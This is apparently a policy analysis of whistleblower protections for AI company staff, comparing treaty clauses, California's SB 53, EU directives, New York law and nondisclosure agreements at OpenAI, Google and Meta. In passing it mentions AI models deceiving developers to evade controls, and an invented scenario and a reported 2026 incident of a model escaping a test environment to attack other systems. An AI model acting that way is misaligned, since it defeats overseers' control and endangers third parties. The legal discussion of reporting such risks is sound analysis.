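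The Maritime Labour Convention of 2006 has the firmest wording, requiring each member to prohibit and penalise the victimisation of seafarers who complain. Ships must have a complaints procedure, and a seafarer can also complain to officials in a foreign port, who must take steps to keep the complaint confidential. Those officials can detain a ship over serious breaches, so another state has direct power over the employer whenever the ship docks. An AI company's data centre stays in one country, so an AI treaty would need inspection rights to achieve anything similar. The maritime clause also covers a single occupation, which makes detail easier to agree on.

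Governments have put more detail into non-binding texts. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2014)7* covers anyone in the public or private sector who reports a threat or harm to the public interest that they learned of through work. It could cover an AI engineer who reports a danger that broke no law. In its 2021 recommendation on foreign bribery, the OECD asks members to make employers prove that an action against a whistleblower was not retaliation, and suggests that they consider financial incentives for reporting.

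### What happened after states signed

According to UNODC, about 70% of the states that completed the first round of reviews under the UN Convention against Corruption received a recommendation to consider strengthening their application of Article 33. Almost half of these states also said they needed technical assistance. Some recommendations were to consider adopting or amending a law, and others to make existing protection work better. The 70% is not a rate of violation, because the article demands so little, and the other 30% did not necessarily have good laws.

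There seems to be no complete count of protection laws among the convention's roughly 190 parties, and any count depends on which laws qualify. A 2019 report for the Council of Europe listed 21 European states with whistleblower laws, either general or limited to certain fields. The list included the Czech Republic, Finland and Poland, which all told the organisation two years later that they had no dedicated law. Robinson and Feinstein's figure of 21 out of 48 is more recent but covers only a minority of the parties. In a separate 2025 review of 31 countries, the UNCAC Coalition called implementation inconsistent.

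Article 32 of the same convention offers a rough test of stronger wording, since under it states "shall" take appropriate measures, within their means, to protect witnesses. UNODC's study found adequate programmes in a considerable number of countries, but many others, especially in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, had no comprehensive programme. Authorities in those countries said that witnesses were afraid to testify and that prosecutions had failed as a result. The study gives no percentage to compare with the 70% for Article 33, so it cannot show that "shall" produced more protection than "shall consider".

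The stronger wording of Article 32 changed the reviewers' task, because they had to decide whether a state complied. They excused a few small countries for stated reasons, such as the difficulty of hiding a witness on an island with very few inhabitants. UNODC also found at least one state that passed a law protecting witnesses, experts and informants in corruption cases after comparing its legislation with the convention. This is fairly direct evidence that a treaty can lead a state to pass a law, though it comes from only one country.

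The European record is less encouraging about mandatory wording on its own. The Civil Law Convention took effect in 2003, but three years later, according to the Council of Europe evaluation, only four members of its anti-corruption monitoring group had dedicated whistleblower laws: Norway, Romania, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom and the United States had not ratified the convention, and the British law, passed in 1998, predated it. Romania passed its law in December 2004, when it was a candidate for EU membership and the EU was encouraging candidates to protect whistleblowers. Some parties may have regarded their ordinary dismissal law as appropriate protection, which the wording arguably allowed.

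The EU Directive had a more visible effect than the Council of Europe's recommendation. Germany reported in 2021 that it had not implemented the recommendation but was drafting a law because of the Directive. The Czech Republic had tried and failed since 2015 to pass a law based on the recommendation. Seven of the 23 states that answered the survey had no dedicated law, and four of those were preparing one to meet the Directive. Most EU members missed the Directive's deadline, but governments that had done little under the recommendation did start to legislate.

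A detailed EU directive works partly because the EU's court can fine states that fail to adopt it. The same text in an AI treaty without such a court might achieve much less. Under the Aarhus Convention, for example, the compliance committee found that Belarus had breached Article 3(8) by harassing anti-nuclear campaigners. In 2021, after Belarus shut down an environmental group, the other parties voted to suspend its privileges under the convention, and it left the following year.

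In December 2023 the Conference of the States Parties (2023), the meeting of the corruption convention's members, adopted Resolution 10/8 on protecting people who report corruption. Robinson and Feinstein credit the resolution with speeding up reform and count 13 countries in their survey that have passed new laws or reforms since 2023. They also credit the EU Directive with bringing national laws closer together, and several EU states adopted it late, during the same period. Their survey therefore cannot separate the resolution's effect from the directive's.

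### Whether a weak clause means compliance on paper

Supporters of a detailed duty can reply that a weak clause lets a government claim compliance while changing nothing. Article 33 does allow this. National laws also tend to have gaps on the points that decide real cases. In Robinson and Feinstein's survey, about 18 of the 48 countries made the employer prove that its action was not retaliation, and only three addressed the use of nondisclosure agreements to prevent or punish reports. After two decades under a general duty, most of these countries still lacked rules that the MIRI draft or the OECD recommendation would require.

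But a detailed clause can also lead states to pass laws that meet its terms and then enforce them poorly. UNODC found that poor implementation was a problem regardless of the legal framework. Robinson and Feinstein report that many of the authorities responsible for whistleblowers lack money, independence or the power to order remedies. A state could copy a model statute in full and assign enforcement to an office with three staff. Other governments would find weak enforcement harder to detect than a missing paragraph in a law.

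The weak clause in the corruption convention had some use, because it put whistleblower protection on the agenda of every review and gave campaigners something to cite. Resolution 10/8 set out comprehensive principles and rejected tests based on the reporter's motives, but it came twenty years after the convention and does not bind states as a treaty would. If negotiators agreed in 2027 that states "shall consider" protecting AI company employees, and progress was equally slow, comparable principles would arrive in 2047.

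## What employees may report, and which workers are covered

Negotiators would have to decide what employees may report. Most whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried the signatories of the 2024 open letter involved no illegal conduct. A law's material scope is the kinds of wrongdoing or danger that a protected report may concern, and its personal scope is the people it protects. California, the European Union and New York each define both scopes differently, and bills in the US Congress would define them differently again.

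### California's two tiers

In California, any employee may report a violation of SB 53, but only safety staff may report a danger that violates nothing.

Protection for reports of violations comes largely from an older law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It forbids employers in every industry from retaliating against employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) expressly preserves this right for staff who don't work on safety and adds to the violations they can report. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, lists the additions, which include misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unreported safety incidents, missing transparency reports and a company's failure to follow its own published safety framework.

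Bommasani, Singer and colleagues pointed out in their report for Governor Newsom that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The duty to follow the framework now makes such a release a violation for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and any of their employees may report it. Developers with less revenue have no such duty, even if their models are just as large.

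LawAI's reading seems correct because the clause on other employees refers specifically to the right of employees who are not "covered employees" to report violations of SB 53, although these employees would sue under the older law. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds the clause unclear and takes it almost as an admission that the law leaves many of them out.

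Covered employees have a further right under SB 53. Even if the company has complied with every rule, they may report a danger that arises from a catastrophic risk, as long as it is "specific and substantial" and threatens public health or safety. The statute defines covered employees as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which are:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to death, injury or property loss
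- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

It is unclear how many people this definition covers. LawAI notes that stolen weights could cause property loss, so anyone working on information security might qualify. A narrow reading would cover only the safety team, or perhaps only its members who deal with catastrophic risk. Lena, whose job was to test whether models could evade their controls, would qualify on either reading. An engineer who maintains the training cluster and notices the same thing in the logs would not know whether they were covered until a court decided.

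The right to report dangers also depends on the employer, because SB 53 applies only to companies whose models exceed its computing threshold. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two such companies, OpenAI and xAI. Others have probably passed the threshold since then.

### The size and type of harm

SB 53 counts a danger as a catastrophic risk only if a single incident could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

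The single-incident test could exclude large harms that build up slowly. LawAI gives the example of a model that threatens hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times. A chatbot that gave hundreds of patients fatal medical advice would probably fail this test, and would also fail the test for type of harm. A cyberattack that a person directs a model to carry out fails the type-of-harm test too, however much damage it does, unless the model also evades someone's control.

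SB 53 narrows the definition further with several exclusions. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The law also excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. Luskin objects to the last exclusion because the nuclear tests in Nevada were lawful and still harmed people's health.

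### How contractors lost their protection

SB 53 began mainly as a whistleblower bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, which combined protection for people who report "critical risks" with a plan for a public computing cluster. Later amendments added publication duties, and the whistleblower protections covered contractors until September.

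Amendments dated 5 September removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing six days later, lists this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The bill also lost its requirement for independent audits. The committee noted that outside auditors and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, would no longer be protected. The business groups quoted in its analysis objected to a special whistleblower regime for one industry and to the vagueness of "danger", but they did not mention contractors, so the reason for removing them is unclear.

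Covering outside workers matters because AI companies often hire them for the work that reveals dangers. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that outside evaluators are the best placed to oversee models because they don't face the same conflicting incentives as staff. If a company ignores an evaluator's warning, SB 53 does not protect the evaluator for taking it to the board or a regulator, and a nondisclosure agreement may forbid doing so.

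LawAI suggests that contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could still try to claim protection as employees. California's Labor Code helps them because it generally presumes that a paid worker is an employee unless the hiring company shows, among other things, that the work is outside its usual business. Testing models is part of an AI developer's usual business. However, the company could reply that the legislature considered protecting contractors and decided against it. Someone employed by a separate evaluation firm would have an even weaker claim, since the developer never hired them personally.

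### Europe protects more people but starts from breaches

Article 4 of the EU Whistleblower Directive covers almost anyone who learns of a breach through work. It includes employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and people who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Former staff and job applicants also qualify, as do colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work, and companies connected with the person reporting. A red-teamer at an outside firm would therefore qualify, and the firm itself would have some protection if the developer cancelled its contract in retaliation.

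LawAI criticises SB 53 for not protecting whistleblowers' relatives, since spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. An engineer might risk her own job but not her husband's. Section 1102.5 forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee because a family member reported a violation, but this helps only if both work for the same employer.

The Directive is narrower in one important way, because the report must concern a breach of EU law in one of the listed fields. Article 87 of the AI Act adds breaches of that act to the list. A breach includes conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without violating its wording, and the Directive also covers potential breaches that are very likely to occur. But it does not require member states to protect someone who reports a danger that no EU rule addresses.

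Member states may go further than the Directive. French law also protects people who report a threat or harm to the general interest, provided they act in good faith and receive no direct payment for reporting. This gives an engineer in Paris a ground for reporting a danger that breaks no law, which the Directive alone would not provide.

### New York, Illinois and the federal bills

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees in any industry who report conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Dangerous conduct does not have to be illegal for the report to be protected. The law sets no minimum number of victims, and LawAI reads it as covering a risk of significant harm to even one person. Since 2022, the law has also covered former employees and individual independent contractors.

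Sayidali and colleagues write that states mostly protect only reports of legal violations, and they name New York as the exception. Illinois is also an exception because, since January 2025, its Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report conduct by their employer that they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

Both states also have frontier AI laws that take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed protected employees and contractors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final version appears to have dropped those provisions. This makes little difference for reports of violations, because section 740 already protects an employee who reports a breach of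 any law, which will include the RAISE Act. Illinois's general act likewise protects reports of breaches of the state's AI law, SB 315, so that law doesn't need its own whistleblower clause.

Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would create similar protection nationwide for people who work on AI. It would protect reports of breaches of federal law, security vulnerabilities, and substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security. Luskin writes that the original bill covers contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues write that the June 2026 defence-bill amendment added them.

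Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December 2026. The bill was still in committee in June, a year after its introduction, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The amendment depends on the annual defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' texts in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's was still the one from its Armed Services Committee. The Senate had therefore probably not yet voted on the amendment, and there seems to be no report of its adoption since. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) describes a draft of the House bill that contained some protection for people who report AI incidents, but only in a Defense Department programme.

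### How sure an employee has to be

SB 53, section 740, and the Directive all use a version of the reasonable-belief standard, so an employee can be wrong and still be protected. Sayidali and colleagues describe the federal bills as doing the same.

Good faith is a different test, which lawyers define in two ways. It can mean that the reporter honestly believed the report, even on poor evidence, and this is an easier test to meet than reasonable belief. It can also mean that the reporter had decent motives, as in the *Guja* decision. If a treaty used the phrase without defining it, each court would have to choose between these meanings.

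SB 53 uses both standards. A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the company's anonymous internal channel, but is protected from retaliation only with reasonable cause. LawAI points out that someone could therefore use the channel properly, on an honest but poorly supported suspicion, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company discovered their name and dismissed them.

SB 53 requires whistleblowers only to have reasonable cause to believe that a risk is foreseeable and material, so Luskin seems too pessimistic in arguing that they would have to show that it is. But their belief must cover every part of the statute's definition of the risk, including the number of casualties or the amount of damage. An employee may have excellent reasons to think a model is dangerous and still have little idea whether it could cause $300 million or $3 billion in damage.

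### A model that may escape

In another invented case, Omar runs cybersecurity tests at a large AI developer. He finds a flaw in the sealed environment where the company is testing a new model, and believes the model could escape and attack other companies' systems. He guesses this would cause $200 million in damage but hurt nobody. No law clearly forbids the test. His manager refuses to stop it, so Omar writes to the authorities, and the company fires him.

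This resembles the escape of an OpenAI model into Hugging Face's systems in 2026. Members of Congress reacted quickly. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* on 23 July that a new House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill does not seem to be meant as a protection for staff, and it would not obviously help Omar.

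**San Francisco.** Omar is probably a covered employee, and SB 53's list includes a model evading its developer's control. But he expects $200 million in damage, a fifth of the $1 billion property threshold, and no casualties. If that is all he believes, he has no protection for reporting the danger.

Omar might do better to look for a violation. SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If the company promised in its published framework to test such models only in a secure environment, Omar can report that it broke that promise. If it promised only to take "appropriate measures", he has much less to report. The company writes the framework, so it has some control over which violations its staff can report.

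Even after a model escaped, the company might have no duty to tell the state, because loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The company would have to report an escape without injuries if the model had deceived it in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk, or if harm resulted from a risk the statute defines as catastrophic.

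New York's Section 740 has no dollar threshold, so the size of the loss is less of a problem. However, the danger must be to public health or safety, and Omar expects only property damage. He has a good argument if the systems at risk belong to hospitals or a power company. If they belong to an online retailer, the AI company can argue that lost sales don't endanger health or safety. A plausible risk of serious injury to one person might help him more than the $200 million in property damage.

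**Paris.** Under the Directive, Omar's report must concern a breach. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep the models secure. It sets no minimum amount of damage, but it generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Omar's claim would therefore be stronger if the company were testing a model it already sold. For a new model, he would do better to rely on the French rule on threats to the general interest.

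**The federal bills.** Omar could argue that the model poses a substantial and specific danger to national security as well as to public safety, which would help his claim because the danger is an attack on computer systems. He might also report the flaw as a security vulnerability, though the bill defines that as a lapse that could let someone acquire the technology, such as by theft. He would have a reasonable claim under either proposal if Congress had passed it.

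Omar faces another problem besides the dollar threshold, because SB 53 also requires a danger to "public health or safety", even though its definition of catastrophic risk includes damage to property alone. A court would presumably interpret "safety" broadly enough to give the property threshold some effect, but an employee could not be sure of that. A treaty meant to cover attacks on computer systems would do better to mention serious damage to property or infrastructure.

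### What the threshold means when the damage is uncertain

Omar's $200 million is only a best guess. If he thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the damage from an escape would be between $20 million and $2 billion, there is about a 24% chance that it would exceed $1 billion. If his two-in-three range is narrower, from about $60 million to $600 million, the chance is about 8%. Both figures assume that his uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the damage by ten.

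Omar also has to consider whether the model will escape at all. If he puts the chance of escape at 10%, the overall chance of more than $1 billion in damage is about 2.4% with the wide range and 0.8% with the narrow one. SB 53 requires a "foreseeable and material risk" but sets no minimum probability. A lawyer could reasonably tell him that both figures meet this standard or that neither does. His protection would then depend on how he had described his uncertainty in an email, since the company would quote his best guess against him.

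The threshold can also exclude a danger with a higher expected cost than one it covers. A 2% chance of $2 billion in damage might qualify, although its expected cost is $40 million. A 90% chance of $900 million in damage has an expected cost of $810 million but would not qualify unless the damage could turn out to be larger. Employees who wanted protection would therefore have a reason to emphasise the worst case, which a regulator should not want an expert witness to do.

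### For and against a high threshold

Unless the legislature amended the bill, three business groups (CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association) opposed any protection for reporting dangers that don't involve illegal acts. In a letter quoted by the Assembly committee, they argue that existing laws are deliberately tied to illegal acts so that everyone knows which reports qualify. They add that researchers experimenting in new areas often disagree about what is risky, and that "specific and substantial danger" can be interpreted in different ways. On this view, a company could be sued whenever it dismissed someone who had lost a technical argument.

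The concern is reasonable, but the groups overstate how much existing law covers. They cite section 6310 of California's Labor Code, which concerns unsafe working conditions and would not help Omar. They also say the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of dangers to public health, but it mainly protects reports of fraud against shareholders and breaches of securities rules.

If a law protects reports of danger, there is a case for reserving that protection for specialists. LawAI accepts that safety staff are likely to make better-informed reports, which could matter to an authority with few investigators. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 test results look alarming and 20 of them reveal a real danger. If specialists report 18 of the 20 and 5% of the harmless results, they raise 49 false alarms, and about 27% of their reports are correct. If other staff also report 18 of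 the 20 but report 20% of the harmless results, they raise 196 false alarms, and only about 8% of their reports are correct.

This is a reason to prefer expert reports, but not to set a threshold of $1 billion, because specialists can be as wrong about a $2 billion danger as about a $200 million one. Protecting employees from dismissal also doesn't oblige an authority to investigate every report. The authority could give priority to reports from safety staff while the law still protects everyone else.

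Critics worry more that employees won't report risks. LawAI expects a chilling effect because AI risks are new and hard to quantify. It also notes that the wording suggests a risk of 49 deaths is not serious enough to report. Luskin calls the definitions unprecedented in whistleblower law and expects companies to litigate each qualification. Dodd-Frank, the US law passed after the 2008 financial crisis, has no monetary threshold for protection from retaliation.

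The threshold matters more because SB 53 requires companies to disclose little about specific dangers in advance. A large developer must summarise its risk assessments, but Ganz and Koch point out that, before harm occurs, it need not report the details of a risk or update the assessment when it discovers a new risk. They say this leaves it to an ill-defined group of employees to warn of imminent harm. If those employees believe a danger falls just short of the threshold, the state might not learn of it.

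Nobody has yet measured this effect for SB 53, and the law is too new to have produced many cases. But federal whistleblower law provides some experience with a standard that uses no numbers. Sayidali and colleagues note that it has for decades protected government employees who report substantial and specific dangers, and that courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might occur and how serious it would be. A court can use these factors to reject a speculative claim about the distant future without excluding every danger below a fixed threshold.

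On balance, this seems a better model than SB 53's threshold. SB 53's number gives little certainty to someone in Omar's position, though it appears to give more than this model does. Companies would still face some weak claims. They could defend themselves by showing that no sensible engineer would have seen a danger, and they would usually have the technical evidence to do so.

### What a treaty's list of violations would add

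The statute implementing a frontier AI treaty would make it illegal to exceed the treaty's limits, so fewer cases would require arguments about danger. In California, section 1102.5 would then protect any employee who reported such a violation. The state would not need a new whistleblower law, and the employee would not need to estimate casualties.

Such reports would also largely meet the business groups' demand for clear lines. A technician can often tell whether a building contains more chips than the company has declared, and an accountant can see who paid for them. Neither has to judge how a model might behave. A worker can show reasonable belief in facts like these far more easily than in a 2.4% chance of $1 billion in damage.

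Whether a treaty helped Omar would depend on its terms. The model he was testing would probably exceed the MIRI draft's training limit, and he could report that. A modest treaty that required only incident reports would not help him before the model escaped. A duty to keep models contained during testing would help him most. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add such a duty to a federal AI bill after the Hugging Face incident. That bill had not become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

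Any list would leave out some conduct. A company might split a training run into two parts, each just below the limit, or find a method that produces a dangerous model with a tenth of the permitted computing power. The Directive's definition of a breach would cover the split run, because it includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. The more efficient method might not defeat the purpose of any rule the negotiators wrote. In that case, an employee could report it safely only under a clause protecting reports of dangers. The MIRI draft has such a clause, but it covers only serious risks of human extinction, which would exclude a danger like Omar's.

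If a state joined the treaty but took three years to pass its implementing statute, a company could break the treaty's limits in the meantime without breaking any domestic law. French whistleblower law deals with this by protecting reports of violations of an international commitment that France has ratified. The treaty could likewise require protection for reports of conduct that violates it, even if the state has not yet made that conduct an offence.

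A treaty would have to specify which workers it covers as well as which violations they may report, because a list of violations would not by itself protect people whom national law leaves out. California's general law would protect the developer's own accountant, but not necessarily an independent red-teamer or an electrician employed by a building firm, either of whom might know about an undeclared data centre. Article 4 of the Directive is the best available wording because it covers anyone who learned of a breach through work, regardless of who employs them.

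## Nondisclosure agreements, trade secrets and state secrets

A person protected by a whistleblower law may still have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Lena, the safety tester in San Francisco, would probably have signed one on her first day. A lawsuit can be a form of retaliation, but a company that sues her for breaking the agreement can use the signed document to support its case. If she is too afraid of breaking the agreement to report anything, she will have no retaliation claim to bring.

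### How companies use contracts to keep staff quiet

Technology companies commonly ask staff to sign nondisclosure agreements, which forbid them to reveal confidential information. Much of that information is legitimately secret, such as training methods, customers' data and model weights. But an agreement with no exception for reports to authorities also covers the logs that Lena would want to send to the Attorney General.

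A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even when it is based entirely on public facts. A former employee who signed one could not write that the company's published safety framework was too weak.

Both promises are easier to enforce when the company can cancel a person's equity. A company normally has to sue to get damages for a broken promise. If the contract lets it cancel the person's shares, it can do so without suing, and the former employee has to sue to get them back. Suppose someone holds $2 million in shares and is 95% sure that, if they spoke out, the company would back down or lose in court. The remaining 5% chance of losing the shares is an expected loss of $100,000, before legal fees.

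### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI by mid-April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper saw the agreement and described its terms in May (quoted in Willison, 2024). It barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

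Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Sayidali and colleagues put its value at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo kept his right to criticise the company, but a nondisclosure agreement still barred him from revealing confidential information.

Soon after Piper's report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He called the provision a mistake and wrote that he had not known about it. Piper then reported that Altman's signature was on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity, though he may not have read them closely.

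OpenAI told Piper that it was contacting former employees who had signed the standard agreement, to confirm that they would keep their equity and to release them from the ban on criticism. Outsiders could not easily check whether it had contacted everyone, because anyone still under the agreement would have broken it by speaking up.

An ordinary anti-retaliation law would have done little to protect Kokotajlo. OpenAI put his equity at risk because he would not sign a document, and he had not yet made a report that the company could punish. A treaty clause that forbade only retaliation would not cover this kind of pressure.

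ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that other insiders filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, and that a letter of 1 July 2024 asked the SEC's chair to act on it quickly. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024), the letter alleged that OpenAI had prohibited staff from telling the SEC about violations of securities law and had required them to give up any right to the SEC's financial awards for whistleblowers.

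Grassley (2024), the senator behind the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, wrote to Altman on 1 August that the agreements might be stifling protected disclosures to regulators. The SEC does not seem to have published a decision on the complaint, so the claim that OpenAI's terms broke the law remains an allegation.

### Google and Meta in 2026

Other companies still use similar terms. In November 2026 the Washington Post examined a contract from Google DeepMind's British operation that prohibits staff for life from publicly criticising the company. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) recounts that the dispute grew after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October over Google's military work and decided to ignore the clause. Colleagues then found similar clauses in their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion about it. Google has not disclosed how many people the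 lifetime ban covers.

Google says it does not apply the restriction to former employees. It has removed the lifetime part from new contracts, but staff want it taken out of the old ones too. Their request is reasonable, because a company can more easily start enforcing a term it has kept than restore one it has deleted. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) repeats a quote from the Post in which one employee said that if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

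The clause is probably unenforceable in part. Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids an agreement insofar as it would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. But British law protects only certain disclosures, and much public criticism would not qualify.

Companies sometimes enforce such terms. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former public policy director at Facebook, published a critical memoir in 2025. According to *Meta Has Legally Gagged a Former Employee From Spilling Its Dark Secrets* (Wilkins, 2026), Facebook's owner, Meta, successfully argued that she had broken a non-disparagement contract, and she may no longer promote the book. Her lawyers allege that Meta also monitors her public appearances. Meta disputes both her book and her legal case.

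In a lecture in November 2026, Wynn-Williams urged the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, to extend a plan to restrict nondisclosure agreements so that it covers agreements people have already signed and protects AI insiders. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026) describes the plan as freeing victims of crime or workplace harassment to speak to whomever they like. An engineer who has seen an alarming test result would not normally fall into either group.

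### What five laws do to a silencing clause

A law can make a silencing clause void, punish the employer for using it, or give the employee a defence if the company sues. Each approach leaves a gap that the others can fill. If the law only voids the clause, the company risks nothing by leaving it in the contract to frighten employees. If the law only punishes the employer, it works only if somebody investigates. If it only gives the employee a defence, the employee must be willing to face a lawsuit.

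California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. It goes further than the older general law by expressly naming contracts; the California Legislature's summary of the bill says the older law applies to an employer's rules, regulations and policies. Because the ban also covers enforcement, a company cannot rely on an agreement that Lena signed before 2026. A second ban, on contracts that prevent reports of any breach of law under section 1102.5, is weaker on this point because it forbids only entering into them.

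SB 53 does not declare the forbidden terms void, though a court would presumably refuse to enforce them, since the company may not lawfully do so. As with retaliation, the state's civil penalty does not apply, so the employee has to sue. The ban would not have freed Kokotajlo to criticise OpenAI in public, as he wanted, because it covers only reports inside the company or to authorities. It also refers to employees without mentioning former employees.

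**The EU Whistleblower Directive.** *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) uses all three approaches. Under Article 21, people who follow the directive's reporting rules do not break any restriction on disclosure, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was necessary to reveal a breach. If the company sues them for defamation, breach of secrecy or disclosure of trade secrets, they can rely on the report to have the case dismissed. They are also not liable for how they obtained the information, unless obtaining it was a crime in itself, such as hacking a manager's account.

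Article 24 prevents any agreement from waiving or limiting these rights, including an agreement to send future disputes to private arbitration. Article 23 requires member states to penalize anyone who hinders a report or brings vexatious proceedings against the person who made it, but each state decides how large the penalties are. The ban on hindering reports could cover an employer that threatened someone's equity before any report was made, whereas a ban on retaliation would not.

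US securities law takes a similar approach. SEC Rule 21F-17, reproduced in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement. The main exception protects communications between lawyers and their clients.

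The SEC has interpreted the rule broadly. In a settled case described by Mondaq, the SEC considered it a violation for an employer to make separation pay conditional on a statement that the employee had not filed a complaint with any federal agency. One federal court has rejected an argument that the SEC exceeded its authority by applying the rule to any "person", according to the National Law Review. This breadth matters for AI companies that are not listed on a stock exchange, such as OpenAI when the insiders complained.

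The rule punishes the employer, but it does not expressly void the clause or give the employee a defence in a private lawsuit. The penalties can be small. In the first case, the engineering company KBR paid $130,000, according to the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, which represented the whistleblower. Kokotajlo alone had about fifteen times as much at stake. The rule is also narrow. A report about a dangerous model would qualify only if it concerned securities law, for example because the company had misled investors about the danger.

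The US **Defend Trade Secrets Act** of 2016 gives employees and contractors immunity under federal and state trade-secret law when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in court filings made under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements. An employer that leaves it out of an employee's agreement cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the act. Whistleblower Network News reports that the OpenAI whistleblowers' lawyers cited this law alongside Rule 21F-17.

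The immunity has gaps that matter for a treaty. It refers only to liability under trade-secret law, so a company could still try to sue for breach of contract. It does not cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, such as the one Omar found when he tested the sealed environment. The officials it lists as recipients do not include a treaty body or a foreign government.

**The EU Trade Secrets Directive.** Article 5 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) requires courts to dismiss a trade-secret claim against someone who revealed "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. Misconduct covers more than illegality, which could help Omar in Paris. EU Monitor lists two further exceptions, for workers who inform their representatives and for the protection of other legitimate interests that the law recognises. The Whistleblower Directive also makes it lawful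 to disclose a trade secret in a report that meets that directive's conditions.

| Law | Voids the clause | Punishes the employer | Gives the employee a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Not expressly, but forbids enforcing it | No state penalty; the employee can sue | Not expressly |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, where it limits protected rights | Yes, under national law | Yes |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Not expressly | Yes | No |
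| Defend Trade Secrets Act | No | Only by limiting what it can recover | Yes, against trade-secret claims |
| EU Trade Secrets Directive | No | No | Yes, against trade-secret claims |

### Whether protected reports could leak dangerous information

Companies and governments have a serious reason to resist such laws, because employee reports could expose dangerous information. A model's weights are a file, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. Winning a lawsuit would not undo the theft. Even the California Legislature, which supported whistleblowers, found that employee reports "may contain information that could threaten public safety" if the public saw them.

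Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are turning to trade-secret lawsuits against competitors and former employees. Another worry is that an engineer leaving for a rival could copy files, send a few to a regulator and then claim protection as a whistleblower.

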